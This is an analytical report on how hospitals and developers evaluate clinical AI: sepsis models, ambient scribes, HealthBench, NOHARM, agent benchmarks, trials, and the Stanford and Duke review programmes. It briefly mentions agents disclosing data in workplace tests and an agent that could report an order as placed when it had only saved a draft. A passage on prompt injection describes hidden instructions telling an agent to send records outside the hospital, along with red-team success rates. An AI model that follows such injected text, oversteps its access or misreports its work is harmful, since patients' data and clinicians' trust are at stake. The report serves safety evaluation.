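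Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, ran a silent trial before deciding whether to use the second version of a sepsis prediction model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 more at nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A vendor and a hospital could both test the model honestly and get different results by using different definitions, so a contract that guarantees a level of accuracy needs to specify the definition.

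Harris Health, which runs public hospitals in Houston, switched on version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, nearly 18 months after Michigan's paper reported its faults and a month after Epic released the replacement. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) checked 145,885 emergency visits there during 2023. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. When they counted sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, 31% of alerts were correct, but half of those came after sepsis had begun.

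According to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues' study, 95 organisations used version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 used version 1. Some of those still using version 1 may have tuned it well, while others may lack the staff to train version 2.

### The alerts during COVID-19

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) documents drift in the first model's alerts across four health systems. In the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned surgery.

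At Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital acted quickly, but the change was very large, and a slow decline over two years might not have led to any complaints.

The researchers counted the alerts but did not measure how many were correct. The remaining patients were sicker than usual, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even so, many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and that response did not necessarily suit patients with a viral infection. No test before deployment could have covered a disease that did not yet exist, and only the hospital could switch the alerts off within days.

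### Errors in notes drafted by ambient scribes

In an editorial published with the Michigan study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente predicted that hospitals might find it impossible to validate more complex models. More of the responsibility would then fall on developers, who would have to publish performance figures or share their code and data. Ambient scribes are far more complex than a sepsis score, but they are easier to check in one way, because the doctor who reads the draft was present at the visit.

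*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors who volunteered used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day. The ratings took a median of 38 seconds.

| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 notes |
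|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| Invented something that nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed a real remark by mistake | 9.3% |
| Wording that might lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

In one draft, the AI scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. In another, it wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. It also listed a spouse's anxiety drug as one patient's own.

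If the 5.3% rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had a serious error. The sample was small, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. The doctors were early adopters judging their own visits, and they could notice an omission only if they remembered what had been left out.

Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in each draft, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of drafts untouched, which was not necessarily careless, since the raters found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they checked. The hospital did not match the edits to the errors, so it is unclear how many dangerous errors reached the final record. It also relied on the vendor for the editing data and, because of technical problems, received data on individual notes for only 960 of them. A hospital that plans to monitor a scribe through the vendor's statistics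 should make sure it will receive them.

Published error rates for scribes often look much lower than those at Davis, largely because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, cites rates of invented content of around 1% to 3% and warns that some studies use much narrower definitions than others. Rates also depend on the unit, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate per sentence to a hospital that needs the rate per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences they checked in AI-written notes. If errors occur independently, a 20-sentence note with that error rate has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention.

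The same kinds of error appear in other products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care, and all six left something out. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, and one scribe repeated 8 of these and the other all 10. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's comment about not hearing well. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language cannot catch such an error by reading the draft, so a hospital with many interpreted visits needs to test scribes on those visits separately, with a bilingual reviewer.

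*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, also relied on clinicians to audit a random selection of their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary, which leaves only the output to measure. The output is enough for this purpose, because a second reviewer with a recording of the visit can find omissions without knowing about the model. However, recordings need patients' consent, and listening to them takes far longer than 38 seconds.

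None of these studies covers replies to patients' messages, which many US hospitals now use AI to draft. A wrong reply goes straight to the patient, who may act on it before any other clinician reads it.

### Who found the faults, and where

In the best-documented cases, the hospitals using the tools found the faults. Researchers at Michigan exposed the sepsis model's weakness about three years after its release, nurses noticed the surge in alerts within weeks, and doctors at Davis found the scribe's errors within hours of each visit.

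Other hospitals learned of the results much later. The first Michigan study, the silent trial in Massachusetts and the Davis pilot were each published 19 or 20 months after data collection ended. That delay did limited harm with the sepsis model, which changed once in four years. But the company behind an AI scribe may replace the underlying model several times in 20 months, so a published error rate probably describes a product that no longer exists. Incident-reporting systems could pass on warnings faster.

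Nearly all of this work comes from large academic centres with their own data scientists. Harris Health serves a poorer population, but its study also had authors from two medical schools. Little is known about what happens when a small hospital with no such staff uses the same tools.

Even with more staff, a small hospital may have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely within a reasonable time. The two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' silent trial had only 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 50 per hospital, by the most inclusive of the three definitions. If the model caught 40 of 50 cases at one hospital, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from 67% to 89%, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that range to about five points either way would take around 250 cases, which the hospital would need more than two years to collect.

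## Benchmarks and controlled trials of general models

Small hospitals can do little testing on their own, so it helps if others do some of it before a model arrives. Developers and universities do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with a scoring method, and controlled trials, which compare people who use a model with people who do not.

### How OpenAI's HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark from a model developer, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or should not contain, with points attached.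 The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee. The rubric might give 10 points for warning that ibuprofen can cause bleeding, 6 for suggesting paracetamol and 4 for asking about liver disease. It might deduct 10 for telling the patient to stop the warfarin. A reply that meets the first two criteria earns 16 of 20 points, or 80%. If it also tells the patient to stop the warfarin, it earns 6, or 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, so a score of 60 does not mean 40% of the replies were wrong or dangerous.

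OpenAI has since added harder and narrower versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of these cases came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Models therefore probably score lower on HealthBench Professional than they would on clinicians' everyday questions.

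OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, gives these results on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining score differences are weak evidence of quality. It recommends the Professional version instead. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on that version at its launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Comparing models with doctors this way is a little unfair to the doctors, because a busy specialist answers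 a colleague in a few lines and a rubric rewards completeness.

OpenAI tries to correct for this. On the Professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same formula to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, run without extended reasoning, and its score falls from 67.9 to 57.8. The adjustment widens the gap between the two models from 0.3 points to 6.9, though the comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests. A hospital that mainly fears omissions might reasonably look at the raw scores instead.

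The score also depends on the product that uses the model. At the launch of HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. This 11-point gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that buys a scribe or chart assistant from another company cannot assume that the model's published score applies to that product.

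A model with a good average score can also give some bad replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the leading models of the time scored about a third lower on HealthBench in the worst case than on average. A hospital that runs thousands of queries a day will see some of the worst replies.

### What a model-graded score can miss

Doctors could not mark 5,000 replies every time a company updates a model, so another model marks them. The original grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks each reply against each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgements that doctors made to check the grader. The grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, but both rates were only 55% to 75%. Doctors disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases.

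A model's HealthBench score can change considerably depending on which model grades its answers. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models, tested an open OpenAI model with a different grader from the one OpenAI used. At its lowest reasoning effort, the model scored higher than OpenAI had reported for it at its highest. *MeditronFO* attributed the difference to the grader and stopped comparing its results with published HealthBench scores. A vendor that advertises a HealthBench score should therefore say which model did the grading.

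HealthBench's most serious weakness for safety testing is that its grading can miss invented content. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers used a second model to insert errors into HealthBench answers, then had three strong models from different companies grade both versions. Each grader gave the version with the inserted error a lower score in no more than half of the pairs. This is probably because a rubric lists what its author expected to see, so a false statement that nobody anticipated does not lower the score. A high HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely invents things.

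The scores also don't help much in choosing between the leading models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) extracts the 610 conversations about mental health and uses three models to grade each reply. On the 119 hardest conversations, none of the ten comparisons between the five leading models showed a statistically significant difference.

### MedHELM and the range of hospital work

HealthBench tests conversation, but much of a hospital's work is paperwork. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care had used data from real patient records, and that about 64% had covered only licensing exams and diagnosis. With 29 clinicians, the team at Stanford and Microsoft listed 121 medical tasks in five categories. It then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the list, including 12 new ones built on health records, and kept 14 datasets private,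 partly so that models would not be trained on them.

The researchers tested nine models, and a jury of three language models graded the free-text answers.

| Category | Range of scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

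DeepSeek R1 did best, winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. Developers have since replaced all nine models, and current ones would probably score higher, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the differences between categories are still useful. The models did worst at the administrative work that hospitals tend to regard as low-risk, including assigning billing codes to notes. They also did poorly at calculating medical values from patients' notes, which a doctor might expect a computer to get right.

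On 56 answers, MedHELM's jury had an overall agreement with clinicians of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. For the 31 answers that were notes written from a recorded visit, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.31, compared with 0.46 between clinicians. The sample is too small to prove that the jury was worse, but ambient scribes write this kind of note, so a hospital that wants to use a model to check its scribe should first compare that model with its own doctors.

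### NOHARM and the danger of omissions

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often following a model's advice would injure someone, which a test of average quality does not show. They built 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then made ten variants of each case by altering details that should not affect the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

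The researchers then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a steroid. Three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9, where 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm and 9 means that omitting it could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. A model matched each system's advice to the list, and it agreed with doctors slightly more than doctors agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

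Advice from 20 general and medical models and four clinical search tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The clinical search tools, which look up medical sources before answering, made the fewest severe errors.

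These rates are calculated as if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, and the grader often marked advice as missing when a model had only implied it. The rates are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting injuries. The main tests ran in May and June 2026, so the published results do not cover GPT-6.

All the models did worse on the variants, where only irrelevant details had changed. Real records are full of irrelevant details, so a model's score on tidy cases probably overstates how well it would do in practice. The researchers also typed some of the cases into the products that doctors use. Wherever both results existed, the products did worse than the same systems had done in automated tests. The two tests were run on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, testing a product requires using the product itself, and the vendor is the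 obvious party to do that.

NOHARM and HealthBench also conflict to some extent. General models did better on NOHARM when asked for complete recommendations, but OpenAI's length adjustment penalises long replies. A developer that tunes a model mainly for one test could make it worse on the other.

### Agents in simulated health records

Newer products include agents, which can open a chart, read the results and draft an order. Testing agents on live records would be dangerous, so researchers build simulated records.

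OpenAI published the most recent results, for GPT-6 Astra, on 16 November 2026. Doctors had designed the tasks from a clinician's inbox. In one, the model had to read a child's fracture notes and weight, then draft ibuprofen instructions for the parents without sending them. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated the model's work clinically safe in 99% of 325 tasks. Doctors rated it very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments.

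This is a strong result, but 325 tasks is a small sample. If three were unsafe, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.7%, at 95% confidence. For a hospital that handles 2,000 messages a day, that would mean 4 to 54 unsafe drafts daily. OpenAI also ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, which costs more, and a vendor might choose a cheaper setting.

Outside researchers are building similar tests. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of health benchmarks, includes one with 670 checkpoints. Some checkpoints use a program to check whether the agent changed the record correctly, and others use a rubric to assess its reasoning and notes. Checking the record matters because an agent can report that it has placed an order when it has only saved a draft.

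*SimEHR*, from the Stanford research group HealthRex, goes further by imitating the screens of commercial record software. The agent sees only screenshots and has to click, type and scroll as a doctor would. HealthRex argues that most medical benchmarks give the model clean information that someone has already gathered, so they miss mistakes such as overlooking a scanned report or an abnormal result that nobody flagged. The software is free, and a hospital can run it on its own machines with its own charts. It is only a preview with one demonstration task, so it has no meaningful scores yet, but it could eventually let a hospital test an agent on realistic charts before giving it access to a live patient record.

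### Trials with clinicians and patients

Benchmarks test a model without the person who reads its answers. The largest study of a general model in live care took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the study, which examined a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them about possible errors. OpenAI took part in the study.

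The researchers compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, but a difference would be hard to detect because most primary care patients recover anyway. HIT Consultant (2026) lists the error reductions among the evidence for OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026.

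Penda's managers had to encourage clinicians to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues concluded that the results depended on this effort and on fitting the tool into the clinics' routine. A hospital that installs the same software without the coaching cannot assume it will see the same benefit. The results may also not apply to hospitals in rich countries, where clinicians have more specialist support and may make different errors.

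*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), an Oxford study, found a much larger gap between a model's performance and that of its users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use one of three models or any other source they liked, and asked them to identify the likely condition in written medical scenarios and decide where to seek help.

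| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models by themselves | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the several the model gave. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But these models could already produce the right answers in nearly every case, so better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap between the models' results and the users'. Neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Any hospital that plans to give patients a triage chatbot should therefore insist on a test with real people.

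Doctors also leave good advice unused. In a second part of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US doctors, each of whom wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they wanted. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors still scored below the best models working alone. Some never opened the chat. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model and often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. Adding all its suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced a higher score than either the doctors or the model achieved. That combined score is hypothetical, and a doctor who adopted every suggestion from a weaker model would also adopt any bad ones.

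Randomised trials of ambient scribes have mostly tested whether the tools save time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe, or neither. Over two months, Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group. Microsoft's users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial of 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, which found less burnout and about half an hour less documentation a day.

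Neither trial was a proper safety test. The Los Angeles doctors reported occasionally seeing clinically significant inaccuracies, and one reported a mild safety event, but nobody compared every note with a recording. A vendor can truthfully say that a randomised trial supports its scribe even if the trial did not measure how often the scribe leaves out an allergy. The 2026 paediatric emergency trial is a better model for hospitals because it tested the safeguard they rely on, doctors' review, by counting the errors that doctors removed from discharge drafts.

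### Which results carry over between hospitals

Medical knowledge carries over well from one hospital to another. Warfarin interacts with the same drugs in Houston and Cleveland, so hospitals have no reason to each test whether a model knows about them. NOHARM provides some support for this. It published some cases and kept others secret, and systems that did well on one set also did well on the other (a correlation of 0.95). However, all the cases came from one health system, and specialists made minor changes to 61% of them, partly to remove advice that reflected local practice, so even specialist advice varies somewhat from place to place.

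Resistance to misuse should also carry over, since it depends mainly on the model. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a line in a patient's message or a faxed letter telling it to send records to an outside address. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company, tried each scenario up to 15 times and estimated that attackers would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. Few hospitals could devise these attacks themselves, but each hospital decides which records and tools an agent can reach, and therefore how much damage a successful attack could do.

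Results on summarising records carry over poorly to other settings because they depend on which fields the vendor sends to the model and on each department's abbreviations. NOHARM's variants suggest that how staff describe a case may also affect results.

Findings about whether staff check a model's output carry over least from one hospital to another. All 101 doctors in the NOHARM trial had access to the same GPT-5.4 chat, and some ignored it. In Nairobi, the benefit depended on how managers introduced the tool. The FDA's idea of testing the competency of generative devices, somewhat as medical schools test trainees, could cover knowledge before release, but a developer cannot certify how night staff in another city will use its model.

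### What system cards leave to vendors and hospitals

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which accompany new models. The GPT-6 Astra card is long and detailed, with tests of hacking, deception and obedience to restrictions. Its much shorter health section contains the four HealthBench scores and a set of simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a further mental health benchmark but otherwise the same kinds of test.

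These are reasonable tests for a chatbot with more than a billion users, many of whom ask about their health. They are less useful to a hospital, because the health section has no results for turning a recorded visit into a note, summarising a long chart or drafting a discharge letter. A separate section of the card covers factual errors, but OpenAI measured those on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and warns that the rates do not represent normal use. A vendor that builds a discharge tool on GPT-6 Astra therefore has to measure from scratch how often the tool invents content.

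Even published scores can need correction. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing the card, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the original tests. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the correction. A vendor that had copied the first figures into a sales document would still have had to notice the change, and a hospital could not tell from the card which vendors had noticed.

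For agents, OpenAI leaves more of the safeguards to the customer. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) explains that organisations can configure approvals, decide what an agent may access and keep audit logs. The system card gives some idea of how much those settings can help. OpenAI placed models in ordinary workplace software, such as email and sales tools, and gave them tasks designed to cause mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data, in 18.8% of tasks, and in 8.0% when given a policy on when to ask for approval. The same policy made little difference for GPT-6 Astra (3.4% without it and 3.0% with it) and did not reduce data disclosures.

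None of that software was a health record system. A hospital that lets an agent draft orders still has to decide which actions need a clinician's approval and check that the agent stops and asks before taking them.

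## What it costs a hospital to test a general model

Clinicians and engineers, whom many hospitals are short of, have to spend time deciding when an agent must stop and ask, and checking that it does. A hospital can realistically test whether a tool works with the hospital's records and whether staff find the drafts acceptable, but ruling out rare, serious errors is much harder. Stanford and Duke have two of the best-documented testing programmes in the US, and even their published tests are too small to rule out such errors.

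### Stanford's review of proposed tools

Stanford Health Care requires a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable models") of every AI tool proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which begin with an intake meeting between the data science team and whoever wants the tool, usually a clinician, a researcher or a vendor.

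In Stage 1, the team maps how staff would use the tool and simulates how many patients would benefit with the staff available. If a clinic can see only ten flagged patients a week, a more accurate alert may not help any more patients. Finance staff project the costs, and ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives. Stage 2 covers testing on the hospital's own past data, the connection to the record system and the choice of a budget holder. In Stage 3, the team plans a silent trial, then a "loud" deployment in which staff act on the outputs, and then monitoring on a fixed schedule.

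In 2024 the team had enough staff to finish one assessment a month, and it counted each stage as a separate assessment. A tool that went through all three therefore used a quarter of the year's capacity, which fits the team's goal of getting three to five tools a year into use. By then it had completed Stage 1 for six tools, and Stanford's leaders had advanced two. They turned down a tool for spotting heart attacks in the emergency department because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost.

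Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model into a hospital's workflow costs more than $200,000. *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that auditing two models at Stanford took eight to ten months. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford's health system, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

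The six tools were mostly predictive. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only a partial assessment, focused on ethics, so the project could move to a pilot. The simulation and the financial projections would not have shown how often a draft was wrong.

### ChatEHR, a general model inside Stanford's records

Stanford later built ChatEHR, which runs general models from several companies on a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hospital tests ChatEHR's fixed and open-ended uses differently.

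A fixed use, or "automation", applies the same prompt to the same kinds of data each time, for example to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians first agree on the right answers for a set of real cases. The team reruns the automation on those cases whenever a developer updates or withdraws the underlying model, and adds new cases from clinicians' feedback. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records to detect changes in the data that reach the model.

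In two early pilots with this method, doctors could use two thirds of the summaries a model wrote before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, but nurses could use only one eighth of its end-of-shift summaries. Stanford had seven automations in routine use after about 18 months of work.

The chat function is harder to test because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. A silent trial doesn't suit it, since it produces no output until someone types a question. Stanford instead expanded a pilot from 15 users in January 2025 to about 150 in June, and then used another model to check 447 summaries from July against the patients' records. The checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported statements per summary. Executives reviewed the pilot's findings in August and approved a launch to about 7,000 clinicians on 9 September.

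After the launch, the same check on 719 summaries found an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per summary: 0.73 inventions and 1.60 contradictions of the record. Half the summaries had no more than one unsupported statement. The 719 were a 10% sample, so clinicians received roughly 7,200 summaries in those twelve weeks, containing about 5,000 inventions if the checker was right. Many of the inventions were probably trivial. Stanford's main safeguard was a training video that told users to verify the output before relying on it. By July 2026, the system had more than 3,400 users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

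The models themselves cost Stanford only about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents a query. Shah and colleagues estimate savings of $6 million in the first year, but they do not give the cost of the staff who built and tested the system, which is the figure that matters most for a smaller hospital.

### Duke's approval of saved prompts

Duke requires staff to register every algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple rules that clinicians have agreed among themselves (Duke AI Health, *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*). An oversight committee then reviews each tool at checkpoints, from design or purchase through to monitoring. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* lists silent evaluation as one of the programme's four phases. The committee includes senior nurses, data scientists, a hospital lawyer and the head of the research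 ethics board (Duke AI Health, *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*).

Scout, Duke's own tool for searching and summarising records, went through a longer process. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it began with a randomised trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025. Clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and their answers were about as accurate as without it. A manual check of 187 statements found none that Scout had made up. A security review ran from January to April 2026, and the oversight committee approved Scout on 27 April. Duke opened it to 8,306 clinicians' accounts on 9 July, after a training course of about 11 minutes.

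Clinicians can save a prompt in Scout and share it. Duke asks for more evidence as more people use it:

| Users of the saved prompt | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One | No prior test; the user checks each output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least 5 patients |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety, and training material |
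| All eligible staff | Central approval, then continuing automated fact-checks and audits |

By August 2026 clinicians had used 752 saved prompts, two of which had completed central approval. Saved prompts made up 19% of the 80,465 tasks. For the rest, clinicians typed or pasted their own instructions and were the only check on the result. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The scheme also bases its testing requirements on how many people use a prompt, not on how dangerous an error would be, so a prompt that one surgeon uses to list allergies before operations needs no prior test.

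The reviews found a serious fault in April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write prescriptions could spot the mistake. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that prompt and later for all of Scout. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

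Scout's model charges came to about $131,000 over 11 months. The median cost per task fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August. Yeh and colleagues did not count staff costs.

### Smaller tests in Europe and Tokyo

Yuksel describes a European university hospital that piloted its own assistant for a month. Twenty-eight physicians from nine specialties held more than 400 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. They valued it most for pulling together scattered information. These results show that doctors wanted the tool, but they are weak evidence of how often it was wrong.

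Keio University Hospital in Tokyo tested accuracy more directly. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the hospital's record database and gave it six tasks from the infection control team's work. They compared its answers for eight past patients with physicians' answers. The model consistently chose the right search tools. Many hospitals could afford a test of this size, but eight patients are only enough to find common faults.

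### McLeod Health's comparison of ambient scribes

*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) describes how McLeod Health chose an ambient scribe in 2024. McLeod is a non-academic health system in North and South Carolina with seven hospitals and more than 1,200 clinicians, but no dedicated research department.

McLeod picked four vendors from market listings and wrote 15 scripts for common outpatient visits, with complications such as strong accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Staff played the patients, and three of McLeod's doctors conducted the visits over two days in a conference room. McLeod tested three vendors' scribes live and the fourth on recordings. The vendors had to hand over the notes immediately, without editing them.

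Twenty-five evaluators then ranked the notes without knowing which company's product had written them. McLeod dropped one vendor over its price and contract terms. The other three scored 57, 44 and 25 points. The top two demonstrated their products inside Epic's software, and about 90% of the nearly 20 doctors who watched both preferred the vendor whose notes had come second. Technical staff agreed, largely because that product offered more functions beyond note-writing. McLeod's leaders then cancelled a planned side-by-side trial of the two products in clinics.

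The 90-day pilot enrolled 49 clinicians, and Frost analysed the 23 who used the scribe enough to be included. They spent 28.3% less time on each note. McLeod then offered the scribe across the system, and 250 clinicians have since produced nearly 150,000 notes with it.

This was a careful purchase, and other hospitals could copy the blinded ranking cheaply. But McLeod ranked the notes without publishing a count of omissions or invented details, and it did no extra audits during the pilot. The study's closest measure to an error rate is a survey after the pilot, in which 18 clinicians gave the scribe's accuracy a median of 7.5 out of 10. Frost did not calculate the total cost, and the vendor charged no usage fees during the pilot. The vendor has since invited him to join its advisory board.

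Other hospitals have moved faster. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large academic system that launched a scribe everywhere at once.

### How many clean reviews a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital reviews a random sample of n discharge summaries and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

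The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 clean reviews to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At five minutes each, they take 250 clinician hours for one task and one version of the model. The table uses $120 an hour for this time, the figure Shah and colleagues use for a physician's pay in California.

| What the hospital tests | Clean reviews | Clinician hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one model version | 3,000 | 250 | $30,000 |
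| The same task after each of four updates in a year | 12,000 | 1,000 | $120,000 |
| Five patient groups separately, one version | 15,000 | 1,250 | $150,000 |
| Five patient groups, after each of four updates | 60,000 | 5,000 | $600,000 |

The work in the last row would take nearly three full-time clinicians. Each patient group needs its own 3,000 reviews because a tool can be safe on average and still fail often for a small group, such as patients who need an interpreter.

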